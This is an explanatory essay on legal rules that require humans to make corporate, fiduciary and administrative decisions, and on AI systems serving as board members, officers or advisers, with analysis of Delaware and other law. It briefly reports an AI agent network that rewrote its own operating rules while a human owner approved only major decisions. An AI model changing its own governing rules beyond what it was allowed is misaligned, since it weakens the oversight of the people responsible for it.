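# Legal requirements that a human make corporate, fiduciary and administrative decisions

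## What does it mean for the law to require a human decision?

Several branches of law require or assume that a human makes certain decisions. Company law usually allows only humans to sit on a board. Trust law and administrative law limit how far trustees and officials may delegate their powers, and government agencies often have to explain their decisions in terms that a court can review. European data protection law gives individuals some protection against decisions made solely by machines. These rules developed separately and for different reasons, and the penalties for breaking them differ. AI systems now draft, recommend and sometimes make the kinds of decisions these rules cover, so how much each rule requires of the human now matters in practice.

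### Persons, boards and agencies

In law, a "person" need not be human. A natural person is a human being, while a legal person is any other entity, most often a company, that the law treats as able to hold rights, owe duties and appear in court. COHUBICOL's *Legal subject*, an entry in a scholarly vocabulary of law and computing, compares this status to an avatar because it lets the holder play a role in law without having to be a moral being. AI systems are neither natural nor legal persons today. The Law Commission, the public body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, discussed changing that in a 2025 paper. It found it "not clear presently" that any system was advanced enough, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. Legal Cheek's account of the same paper explained that the status affects whether anyone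 can sue the entity or hold it accountable.

A company acts through people. Its shareholders own it and elect directors, who form a board. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs the many American companies that incorporate in that state, the board either manages the business or directs the people who do. Those people include officers, such as a chief executive, whose titles and duties are set by the company's bylaws or a board resolution. Directors and officers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act with loyalty and care for another's benefit. The classic fiduciary is a trustee, who looks after property for someone else. In Britain, under the *Companies Act 2006*, directors owe their general duties to the company itself, and courts interpret those duties in light of rules judges developed long before the Act.

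An administrative agency is a government body that a statute empowers to do a particular job, such as setting prices, granting licences or ruling on benefit claims. In judicial review, a court checks whether the agency acted lawfully and does not normally ask what decision would have been best. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* requires courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority or skips a legally required procedure.

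### Four kinds of rule

The rules that call for a human fall into four kinds, and an organisation can comply with one while breaking another.

Eligibility rules determine who may hold an office. They include the requirement that directors be natural persons, minimum ages, and bans on people with a record of misconduct. These rules don't govern how the holder does the job, so a director who never reads a board paper is still a director. In Britain, the appointment of a fifteen-year-old, or of someone under a disqualification order, is void, which means that in law it never happened. But under the *Companies Act 2006*, the acts of a person acting as a director stay valid even if someone later discovers a defect in the appointment, and the person can still be liable for them. If a company has no human director, the government may direct it to appoint one within a set period of one to three months.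 The company commits an offence, punishable by a fine, only if it fails to comply.

Delegation rules determine who may exercise a power. Delegating means giving someone or something else the power to make a decision that the law assigned to you. A Delaware board may delegate most of its powers to a committee, but only directors may sit on it. For companies formed since July 1996, no committee may amend the bylaws or approve a matter that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. When an agency lets the wrong person decide, a court can set the decision aside because that person lacked authority. Delegation can be hard to distinguish from help. A board keeps its power when it commissions a consultant's report, but arguably gives it away if it resolves in advance to do whatever the consultant recommends, even though its members will still vote.

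Process rules govern how much care a decision-maker must take, what information to gather and what reasons to give. Delaware directors are fully protected when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts, so long as they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. An official may have to give a reasoned decision, with an explanation that a court can test against the evidence. The consequences of a breach depend on who commits it. A careless or disloyal director risks having to pay damages personally. The business judgment rule reduces that risk, because courts presume that directors acted properly, and do not second-guess them, if they decided in good faith, on an informed basis and without a conflict of interest. An agency that breaches a process rule has its decision set aside,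 and often has to start again.

The remaining kind consists of individual rights, which belong to the person affected by the decision. The best-known is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It concerns solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement. A company that violates it faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that American law has no precise equivalent, but he found traces of one. The constitutional right to a jury in criminal cases presupposes jurors who exercise their own judgment. A right to a hearing makes little sense unless a human hears or reads the argument. And in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computer-generated risk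 score could not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender could safely be supervised in the community.

### Signing, checking and deciding afresh

A rule that clearly requires a human may not specify how much the human has to do. Suppose a manufacturer with four factories uses an AI system to track orders, wages, energy prices and freight. The system recommends closing one factory and moving its work to the other three, and the recommendation goes to a director for her vote.

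She might find the recommendation among forty other items, see that the system has been reliable so far, and vote in favour. This is formal approval, in which a human signs or votes for a decision without examining its basis.

A director might instead open the analysis and ask where the freight forecast came from. She learns that the AI system assumed the factory's largest customer would renew its contract at another site, so she calls the sales department and sends the recommendation back with a correction. This is informed review, in which the human examines the AI's output and its basis, and has the authority and time to change it. A director who spots the doubtful assumption an hour before a vote that nobody will postpone cannot carry out informed review, because she has too little time to correct the recommendation.

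In a third version, she starts from the company's problem, which is that it makes more than it can sell. She visits the factory, talks to its manager, and considers a shorter working week or a sale to a competitor, neither of which the system compared. She also considers the AI's recommendation, and may well end up agreeing with it. This is independent judgment, in which a human reaches her own conclusion and uses the AI's output as one input among others. It differs from informed review mostly in its starting point. A reviewer starts by asking what is wrong with the proposal, and so tends to stay within the options the AI produced.

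All three versions can leave the same minutes, with the same vote and signature. Finding out which one took place requires other evidence, such as how long the director had the papers, what she asked, and whether she has ever turned a recommendation down. All three also satisfy an eligibility rule, since a natural person held the seat each time. If the company then lets the system choose which workers to dismiss, it is also making decisions about particular people, and individual rights apply that might not have applied to the closure alone.

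The time a person has to decide often determines which of the three is possible. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law site AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada for an AI tool to work through hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend a ruling on each contested claim for unemployment benefits. A human referee would review every recommendation and then sign or revise it. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Five minutes may be enough to check a short ruling against a thin file, but it is hard to see how a referee could read a hearing transcript in that time. The plan also has the agency investigate the discrepancy whenever a referee disagrees with the tool, whereas agreement takes only a signature, so it is easier for the referee to agree.

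This scale has two limits. First, it measures who decides, not whether the decision is good, so a director who trusts her instincts over a sound forecast may exercise independent judgment and still close the wrong factory. Second, it covers only the last step of a decision. Huq argues that human and machine decisions are less distinct than they seem, because people design and build the tools, and that a demand for a human decision is really about *when* humans take part. In the factory case, somebody told the system to minimise the cost of each unit, perhaps a year before the vote, and that human choice may have contributed more to the closure than anything the director did.

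### What the rules were for

Lawmakers and judges made most of these rules without computers in mind, partly to ensure that there was someone to sue or prosecute. The *Companies Act 2006* introduced the British requirement that a company have at least one human director. According to the official explanatory note, this means that one company cannot be the sole director of another. The concern was that companies could hide behind other companies. When the government later proposed banning most corporate directors, its business department (BIS) explained why in *Corporate Directors* (2014). The Serious Fraud Office had reported that such directors probably added to the opacity that facilitates crime in about a quarter of its cases. The department also feared that they made the individuals who ultimately took the decisions less accountable, and it cited the Institute of Directors' idea that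 a director should be the accountable "human face" of a company. A law review article, *Corporate Directors in the United Kingdom* (2017), replied that these concerns were overstated and that Parliament could address them without a sweeping ban.

Shareholders also need a person they can remove from office. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the shares can generally dismiss a director with or without cause. In Britain, shareholders can do so by ordinary resolution, whatever the director's contract provides, though the director has a right to speak at the meeting first. Although a company can also switch off software, dismissal works partly as a threat, which is effective only against someone who would mind losing the post.

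The requirement that the decision-maker must have heard the evidence comes from a different tradition, that of the courts. Its best-known American statement is in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for agents who bought and sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. The Supreme Court held that, if this was true, the agents had not received the hearing that the statute required. Assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the officer who made the findings had to consider it himself: "The one who decides must hear." The Court applied this rule only to proceedings that resemble a trial, not to ordinary administration. In a second *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court held the Secretary's order void for lack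 of a full hearing.

Rules against automated decisions are the exception, because their drafters had computers in mind. Huq traces them to a 1978 French law that barred courts and administrators from basing any decision that appraised human conduct on an automated profile of the person. A 1995 European directive extended the idea, and the GDPR adopted it. Huq found that the early versions had little practical effect and left little evidence of what their drafters feared. He concludes that no general justification for a right to a human decision holds up, and that people would often do better with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

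A bare signature serves some purposes of requiring a human decision and defeats others. A director who signs a resolution without reading it gives people someone to sue, since her name is on it, but her signature does not ensure that the person deciding has weighed the evidence.

### Why the question arises now

While only people could do executive work, nobody had much reason to separate these purposes. A board might rely heavily on its managers, or a minister on his clerks, but a human still made the judgment, even if it wasn't the person the law had designated. A rule about who had to sign a decision therefore also ensured, in practice, that humans did the thinking behind it.

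AI breaks that connection. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, describes a San Francisco startup whose network of AI agents operates three small digital businesses while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. When two of the agents kept passing the same task back and forth, the network rewrote its own rules so that a coordinating agent now settles such disagreements. Assigning responsibility for stalled work is an ordinary management task. The results are mixed so far. One business has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another is about 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. These are tiny firms, but at a company of any size, having software run the business and a human approve the large decisions would satisfy some of the rules above on paper.

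Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* asks how far the law should allow human directors to rely on AI, and how far it should require them to, since the duty of care could one day count against a director who ignored a better forecaster. On government decisions, the Law Commission has said that creating a coherent legal framework for automated decisions is arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law", in a passage that Notice & Comment quotes.

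For each rule, the open question is whether the law stops an AI from exercising executive judgment (choosing what an organisation will do and weighing what it gives up) or only requires a human to sign what the AI has decided. If a signature is enough, a company or agency could obey every rule while software made its important decisions, and the people who answered for those decisions would know little about them. If the law demands more, some arrangements already in use or planned may be unlawful, and anyone who fears a gradual loss of human control over institutions already has a legal means of slowing it.

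## Can an AI sit on a board or hold a company office?

An AI system cannot be a director under the company laws of Delaware, Britain or Germany. The law is less certain for officers and for managers of businesses that are not corporations, because many statutes don't say they must be human. Several companies have announced AI board members or executives. Most of these announcements had little legal effect, but Kazakhstan's government has elected an AI system to the board of its sovereign wealth fund and given it a vote, even though Kazakh law allows only natural persons to serve.

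### Who may be a director

Delaware requires each member of a corporation's board to be "a natural person", under section 141(b) of its General Corporation Law. That excludes companies as well as software, so shareholders can't get an AI onto the board by electing a firm that the AI runs. The Model Business Corporation Act, an American Bar Association template that most states have adopted in whole or in part, also excludes both by requiring directors to be "individuals". In Germany, section 76(3) of the Stock Corporation Act limits the management board to natural persons with full legal capacity.

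The Delaware section does, however, allow a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, to take powers away from the board and give them to some other "person or persons", without requiring that they be natural persons. An AI is not a person of any kind in Delaware, but a company is, so on its face the section could allow a certificate to transfer board powers to a company that relies on an AI for its decisions. A court might well resist that reading if it left the elected directors with nothing to do.

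British law is looser, because section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires only one director to be human and lets companies fill the other seats. Parliament voted in 2015 to end this. Section 156A bars anyone from becoming a director "unless the person is a natural person", though ministers can make exceptions. But *Directors disqualification and corporate directors*, a note by the law firm Gateley on the economic crime legislation of 2023, described the ban as not yet in force. Ministers had confirmed that they intended to bring it into force but had not said when.

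Software is not a person in law, so it can't be a British director whether or not section 156A is in force. Unless and until the section's ban on corporate directors comes into force, though, a company can appoint one human and one other company to its board, and an AI could make the second company's decisions. If the second company is also British, it needs a human director of its own, who would have to allow this.

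British law also applies many of a director's duties to a shadow director, a person outside the board whose instructions the directors usually follow. Software is not a person, so it does not qualify, even if the board always adopts its recommendations. The business that built or configured the software might qualify instead, but only if the recommendations were really its own instructions.

### Officers and managers

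The rules are less uniform for officers, such as a president or a finance chief. An article on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish commentary, sets out an argument that California would allow a "President AI". Section 312 of the state's Corporations Code specifies which officers a company must have but does not expressly require them to be natural persons. It allows the same "person" to hold several offices, and under section 18, "person" includes a corporation as well as a natural person. Courts usually treat "includes" as widening a definition (the article cites *Hassan v. Mercy American River Hospital*, a 2003 California case), so "person" could perhaps cover an AI too.

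The argument's last step is weak. An open list still needs a principle for what belongs on it, and the obvious one here is that both entries, humans and corporations, can hold rights, owe duties and appear in court. An AI can do none of these. Section 312 also lets an officer resign by written notice and preserves any rights the officer has under an employment contract, which makes sense only if the officer can make a contract. The argument does support allowing a California company to appoint another company as its president.

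Nevada's statute rules out AI officers by providing that "All officers must be natural persons". Under the Model Act, too, the board elects "individuals" to offices.

The gap is wider in limited liability companies (LLCs), an American form of business that protects its owners from the firm's debts without being a corporation. The owners may run an LLC themselves or appoint a manager. The manager of a noncorporate firm can be a legal person (Rhee 2024, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*). One company can therefore manage another, and an AI can do the managing company's work, though the AI can't be the manager in its own name.

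An officer's title may not matter much, because a company can give much of a president's work, such as setting prices or choosing suppliers, to anyone or anything. A vote at a board meeting, by contrast, has legal effect only if a director casts it. A Nevada company could let software do nearly all of a president's job and keep a human in the post to sign whatever needs a signature. The statute would give people someone to question when things went wrong, but that person might not know the answers.

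### Observers, tools and one elected member

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board and would vote on investments. VITAL analysed data on biotechnology companies to predict which would succeed. It had no legal personality, so it could not be a director. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later said that the firm treated it as a board member with observer status, and that the humans had agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL's analysis supported it. This gave VITAL a veto in practice, which most directors do not have, and the rules on who may be a director did not prevent it.

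NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese online games company, announced in 2022 that Tang Yu, an "AI-powered virtual humanoid robot", would be the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, which is a company office rather than a board seat. The company said Tang Yu would serve as a data hub and analytical tool to support daily decisions. Chinese company law bars anyone without full civil capacity from senior management, and software has none, so Tang Yu could not legally hold the office despite the title.

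International Holding Company (IHC), a large Abu Dhabi investment group, was more careful with its wording in 2024. It created the position of "Board Observer" for a system called Aiden Insight, according to the stock exchange notice quoted in Unicase's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). Aiden follows the discussion live and offers analysis and recommendations. An observer can influence a board but has no vote, and the law does not reserve the role for natural persons, so IHC broke no rule by giving it to Aiden.

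SKAI, in Kazakhstan, is the hard case. Samruk-Kazyna is the state's holding company for industries such as oil, mining, railways and telecommunications. The government is its only shareholder and the prime minister chairs its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI as both a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights and a "new tool" for better governance. The prime minister chaired the first meeting in which SKAI took part, on 17 October 2025 (Samruk-Kazyna, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2025). *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting. The fund's annual report chapter, *Board of Directors and its Committees*, dates SKAI's election to 26 September and lists it as attending six of the seven meetings held after that in 2025.

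Kazakhstan's law on joint stock companies provides that a board member "may only be a natural person". When an association of minority shareholders raised this provision, the fund pointed to the separate statute that governs it, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Unicase, a Central Asian law firm, doubted that answer. The fund's statute specifies who elects the board but not who is eligible, and general company law applies wherever that statute has no rule of its own. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator also considers the appointment a breach of national law.

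Official documents classify SKAI inconsistently. According to Unicase, the notice of its election called it an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including SKAI as an ordinary member and four independent directors, all human. A stock exchange notice, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), says the board has "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted. A draft listing document for the fund's railway company, HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". SKAI is probably best described as a director by election and in the fund's own records, though the election looks unlawful.

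A court may never have to decide. The only people who can challenge a Kazakh board's decision are directors who missed the meeting or voted against it, and shareholders if it harms their interests or the company's. Here the only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. SKAI's vote is also unlikely to change much, since the board decides by simple majority. With seven humans voting, SKAI could at most turn a four-to-three result into a tie.

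Unicase asks who would sign SKAI's ballots for absentee meetings, in which board members send in their votes. The fund's board held 16 of its 21 meetings this way in 2025. Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their functions, and an employee who uploads the papers and signs for SKAI is arguably exercising a director's function. The firm advises investors dealing with the fund to consider getting written promises of compensation in case a decision later proves invalid on procedural grounds.

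Mark Freebairn of the recruitment firm Odgers told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, though he called it "very uncommon". Ordinary use looks more like Lloyds Banking Group's, where directors reportedly use an AI agent to help with agendas and pre-meeting analysis.

### Bills that would bar AI from office

Legislators in two American states have proposed explicitly banning AI systems from company office. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, an AI system could not "be designated, appointed, or serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and a purported appointment would be "void" and have "no legal effect". The bill also defines "person" to exclude AI, which would rule out the President AI argument in Ohio. Missouri's *HB 1769* contains the same ban and is similar to HB 1462 of 2025, according to the Missouri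 House of Representatives' summary.

The official records do not show that any of these bills became law. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) lists only one step in the Ohio bill's history, its introduction on 23 September 2025. Missouri's HB 1462 lapsed when the 2025 session ended, and the House's summary of HB 1769 records no vote.

Such bills would mainly affect officers and LLC managers, since directors mostly have to be human already. The only stated consequence is that the appointment is void, so a company that gave an AI the work without the title would face no stated consequence unless a court read "serve as" to cover that arrangement. Another clause of the Ohio bill may matter more. It would require owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI whose recommendations could affect people's welfare, property or public safety, which a human who merely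 held the office would not satisfy. Failure to supervise the AI could count as negligence.

### The case for AI directors

In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) proposes letting each corporation choose whether to have AI directors. Daeenabi argues that the rule requiring directors to be natural persons fits badly with American freedom of contract, that the usual justifications for it fail, and that AI directors can be useful in ways that humans can't. The proposal would also let companies serve as directors.

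In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), the American scholars Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson argued that a company should be able to hire another firm to act as its board, much as it hires an auditor. Such a firm would have a reputation to protect and money to pay damages. If they are right, a good director need not be human. But an AI has no money, and any reputation at stake is mostly its maker's. British lawmakers, by contrast, voted for the 2015 ban on corporate directors partly to make companies more transparent.

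*Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) reviews a more detailed scheme from Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024). Li proposes that AI systems serve as independent directors, who have no significant ties to the company's management. The AI directors would always be a minority of the board, and a company could train them on past board decisions. Li accepts that legislatures would first have to repeal the natural-person rule. She also suggests that legislatures require a minimum number of human directors and give shareholders a statutory right to sue the AI directors.

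Resnick argues in *The Independence Illusion* that human boards are weakest on independence. Directors with no financial ties to a chief executive may still be reluctant to oppose a friend. Resnick's example is the payment company Block, whose board approved a $300 million purchase of a struggling music service from a friend of its chief executive, Jack Dorsey. A Delaware court called the deal "by all accounts, a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' suit because friendship alone does not disqualify a director. An AI has no friends on the board and no career to protect. Resnick answers the objection that an AI would have its designers' biases by saying that engineers can test and correct those biases, and that the fair comparison is with the directors companies have now.

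Rhee thinks an AI with self-awareness and general intelligence could deserve legal personhood and create value as a manager, but he is more cautious about where to start. He would confine it to private, noncorporate firms, because they can already have nonhuman managers and corporations can do more damage to outsiders. His conditions include federal registration, capital to back the AI's limited liability, and rules for removing it.

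Kelley (2026), in *Codifying Command*, argues that AI should vote alongside humans with full authority, and suggests three ways to approximate this before the law changes. A director could give the AI a power of attorney, a company could act as a legal "wrapper" around it, or the bylaws could delegate decisions to it. All three face legal obstacles in Delaware. Courts there do not let directors vote by proxy, and section 141(b) excludes the wrapper from the board just as it excludes the AI. Section 141(a) lets a company reassign the board's powers through its certificate of incorporation, but has no similar provision for bylaws. These approaches would probably work better in an LLC, whose owners can write most of its rules.

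### Liability, removal and loyalty

The most common objection is that nobody could hold an AI director to account. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that a bot can't bear personal responsibility in law and that nobody can vouch for it as "fit and proper". Li's right to sue would not help much by itself, since a defendant with no assets can't pay a judgment. Rhee's capital requirement would at least provide some money to pay one. Human directors may also have less at risk than the objection suggests. Delaware lets companies waive damages for directors who are merely careless, and many do. Those directors are then deterred largely by the fear of disgrace, which a capital requirement can't reproduce in software.

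Removal looks easier, since shareholders could dismiss an AI director as readily as a human one, but software can also change without being dismissed. If shareholders elect an AI director for a year and the supplier updates the model after six months, they then have a director they did not elect. Whoever controls its settings can also change its vote without having to argue for the change. Resnick counts this as an advantage: "We can patch an algorithm. We cannot patch a friendship." But the company's managers, or a supplier they chose and pay, would normally do the patching, and an independent director's job is to supervise those managers.

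Management's influence over board appointments weakens the argument that AI directors would be independent. Resnick himself stresses that companies rarely appoint independent directors without management's approval, and there is no reason to think they would choose AI directors differently. Birchall reports that one chief executive, on hearing about a board bot from the software company Diligent, said he would "immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI". He was half joking and wanted to make his directors nervous.

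SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio, so it depends on a business that the board helps to oversee. It also analyses the board's decisions since 2008. That gives it a longer record to draw on than any other board member has, but it could also repeat the habits of the boards whose work it is supposed to improve.

Li would address several of these worries by keeping AI directors in a minority, but they could still have more influence than their share of the votes. VITAL could block an investment even though it had no lawful vote, and Li acknowledges that human directors may give an AI colleague's views too much weight. Heminway, whom the article did not persuade to suggest an AI director to any board, asks how different such a director would be from the general-purpose AI tools that directors already consult. The formal difference is that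 an AI director would have a vote. But McEnteggart told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. If the directors simply adopt its answer, the AI has in effect decided the matter without being a director.

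## How far may directors let an AI decide for them?

A human board may have an AI system research a decision, draft the papers and recommend an answer, and may then accept its recommendation. In Delaware, at least, the directors may not commit themselves in advance to whatever the system concludes. Between those two cases, the legal question is how much work the directors did, though a Delaware board that did very little will usually pay no damages.

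A board decision that relies on an AI can fail either of the two tests Delaware courts apply, which they take from the scholar Adolf Berle. The first is whether the board had the power to act and exercised it as the statute requires. The second is whether the directors behaved as fiduciaries should.

### Keeping the decision

The first test rests on section 141(a), under which the board manages the company or directs the people who do. Directors can delegate much of their work under that rule, since no board could run a large company alone. But the Delaware Code makes any delegation to an officer or agent subject to section 141(a). Courts also still apply a limit from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), which bars directors from entering an arrangement that substantially removes "their duty to use their own best judgment on management matters".

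The courts gave boards broad discretion in *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). A chief executive's contract let him leave with up to $20 million if he decided in good faith that the board had unreasonably interfered with his management. A shareholder argued that the directors had abdicated their power to run the company. The trial judge agreed that a board may not abdicate "either formally or effectively", but found that this one had not. The contract did not stop the board from overruling the chief executive, and the shareholder had not shown that the payment was too large for the company to bear. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed, observing that business decisions can limit a board's later choices, as when a board that has decided to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles. By the same reasoning, a company may rebuild its warehouses around one supplier's AI, even though overruling the software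 then becomes expensive.

Courts have rejected another four arrangements that come closer to letting an AI decide. In *Clarke*, a board authorised two officers to decide whether to sell all the company's assets, and on what terms, as long as they got more than a minimum price. In *Field*, the directors told an appraiser to set a share exchange ratio within upper and lower limits. In *Jackson*, an appraiser could raise the price that shareholders received in a merger, and in *Nagy* the buyer itself set the price after consulting a financial adviser. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, drew from these cases the common rule that directors who delegate a core task and bind themselves to accept the result can no longer exercise their own judgment.

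The directors in *Field* erred by committing the company before they had seen the valuation, and a more accurate appraiser would not have corrected that error. The competence of the appraiser or the officers did not decide any of these cases. A board therefore can't defend a binding delegation to an AI by proving that the AI values companies better than its members do.

This objection does not apply to a board that merely takes advice. Laster noted that directors are free to follow a chief executive's advice, which is different from being barred by contract from doing anything else. On that view, a board could repeatedly adopt an AI's recommendations without breaching section 141(a), provided it could have refused each time. The word "effectively" in *Grimes* leaves some room to argue that a board that never refuses has abdicated by habit. But so far judges have mainly considered the word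 in cases about financial pressure, such as *Politan*, in which a chief executive stood to collect as much as $1 billion if a third of the board changed.

### *Moelis* and the shareholder's veto

The day before his investment bank's shares began trading in 2014, founder Ken Moelis signed an agreement with the company that required the board to get his written consent for eighteen kinds of action, covering nearly everything a board does. In *Moelis*, the company argued that he held only vetoes. Laster held the consent requirements invalid, reasoning that a board in that position proposes options for someone else to approve, as managers do for a board. A binding agreement that gave an AI a veto that broad would face the same objection. VITAL, the Hong Kong venture firm's algorithm, could block only investments, but investing was the firm's business.

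After Laster's ruling, Delaware's legislature authorised such agreements from 1 August 2024, though not for cases already pending (DLA Piper, 2026). In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the shareholder had sued too late, nine years after the company disclosed the agreement. The court did not decide whether the agreement had breached section 141(a) (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). It also vacated the ruling (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred*, 2026), so the ruling is no longer a binding precedent, but the older cases Laster collected don't depend on it.

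The 2024 amendment, section 122(18), covers contracts with current or prospective shareholders. A company can promise them that it will not take certain actions, or that it will first get the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". An ordinary AI supplier is not a shareholder, so the section does not cover its contracts. But a founder with a consent right could let an AI decide when to consent, since the section does not regulate how shareholders decide. The AI could then block much of what the board wanted to do, even though a human signed the refusals and the board complied with section 141(a).

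A board that handed its power directly to an AI might find it harder than the Moelis board did to argue that a challenge came too late. The Supreme Court allowed that defence because the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its certificate of incorporation, which made the agreement "voidable" rather than void. A certificate can transfer board powers only to a "person or persons", and software is not a person. A court could therefore hold that a transfer to software was void from the start, and delay would then be no defence.

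### Care and the sale of Trans Union

The second test is normally easy to pass, because the business judgment rule presumes that the directors acted properly. They lose that presumption if they were grossly negligent in informing themselves. The leading example is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985).

Trans Union made most of its money leasing railway cars. Its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was approaching retirement when he began looking for a buyer in September 1980. He picked a price of $55 a share and asked the company's controller whether a buyer who borrowed most of the money could repay it within five years. He took the price and the financing plan to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed to the price, and on a Thursday he demanded an answer by Sunday.

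At the Saturday board meeting, Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes and did not mention that he had proposed the price himself. The merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. The finance chief told the directors that his department's studies were not a valuation and that he considered $55 to be at the low end of the fair range. After about two hours they approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a formal event he was hosting, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

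The court held that this was not an informed business judgment and made the directors liable. It objected to how the board had decided, even though the directors were experienced and knew the company, and the price wasn't obviously bad. The five outside directors included four chief executives and a former business school dean, and the price was nearly 50% above the previous day's closing price of $37.25.

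The $55 figure had come from a calculation about loan repayments, and the directors approved it without finding out how Van Gorkom had reached it. A board could easily make the same mistake with an AI's memo. If a manager asks a system what price a buyer could afford, it may return a precise figure that directors later mistake for an estimate of the company's value. Directors need to know what the system was asked, and they can't learn that from the answer alone.

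Directors must also monitor the company between decisions. *Caremark* (1996) arose from allegations that a health-care company had paid doctors for referrals. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors are liable for poor oversight only if the failure is sustained or systematic, as when they have no reporting system at all. The Delaware Supreme Court later held that such a failure breaches the duty of loyalty, and a company cannot waive damages for that breach.

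Mojica, in *AI In The C-Suite*, imagines that the Caremark board had an AI monitor that flagged only 40% of potential illegal payments, and argues that the directors might escape liability because they had a system, however weak. That seems right if they did not know its error rate. If tests had shown that it missed most payments and they left it unchanged, a court could find that they had knowingly ignored a problem. The law therefore gives boards a perverse reason not to test their monitors too closely.

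### Whose reports directors may rely on

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on other people's work, and whether that protection extends to relying on an AI's report depends on the section's exact words. It covers "a member of the board of directors" or of a board committee, so it does not protect a chief executive who follows an AI's advice while acting as an officer.

The director must be "relying in good faith", so a director who never opened a memo did not rely on it. The Trans Union directors invoked this section and lost, because the court required "good faith, not blind, reliance" and found that the oral presentations they heard did not qualify as reports.

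The next item is "the records of the corporation". The section doesn't require a person to have made these, so accounts produced by bookkeeping software would presumably qualify. If filing an AI's merger memo made it a record, as a director might argue, the limits in the rest of the section would have no effect, because a company can file anything.

Apart from those records, the section covers "information, opinions, reports or statements presented to the corporation by" officers, employees, board committees and "any other person". An AI's memo is a report, so the question is whether an AI counts as one of these presenters. "Person" here includes companies, because the legislature wrote "natural person" where it meant only humans, as in the rule on who may be a director. A bank or consultancy therefore qualifies, but software does not. Mojica also concludes that AI fits none of the categories,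 and finds that every case under the section so far involved information that humans had gathered and produced.

The last two conditions would suit software quite well. The director must reasonably believe that the matter is within the person's "professional or expert competence", and someone must have selected that person "with reasonable care". A board could check an AI's past valuations against later sale prices, and many boards do not check their bankers that carefully. But both conditions refer to a "person", and software does not become a person by meeting them.

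Directors have a stronger case when they rely on a report by a human expert who used AI, because the section's requirements apply to the expert, not her tools. If a valuer checks the inputs, tests the result and signs the opinion as her own, the directors are relying on her. If she only forwards the AI's output with a covering letter, it is arguably not her opinion, and directors who know this may struggle to show that they relied on her competence.

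The wording is more generous to directors who rely on insiders. The conditions about competence and selection apply only to the "other person", so directors who receive an AI's memo from their own finance chief need only rely on it in good faith. A company could therefore gain some protection by having an employee present the memo. The AI's developer is harder to treat as an "other person". It is a legal person, but a firm that licenses a general-purpose model doesn't normally present opinions on its customers' mergers.

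Directors can also use the section when the subject is AI itself. In an April 2026 memo summarised by The D&O Diary, the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton advised that boards may rely on managers and experts to assess the risks of AI, but should have "a baseline AI literacy" of their own.

California's version, section 309(b) of its Corporations Code, covers officers and employees whom the director believes to be "reliable and competent", board committees, and "counsel, independent accountants or other persons". A post on JD Supra suggests that AI could fall into the last group if it is a "person", which the Code defines loosely. Supporters of a President AI make the same argument, and it has the same weakness. The argument is arguably weaker here, because "other persons" follows two kinds of professional. California also requires directors to make reasonable inquiries when the circumstances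 call for them, so a director who noticed something odd in the memo could not simply rely on it.

Directors do not breach their duties merely by relying on something these sections don't cover, such as an AI's memo. The business judgment rule would still apply, and a shareholder would still have to prove gross negligence.

### Why a careless approval usually costs nothing

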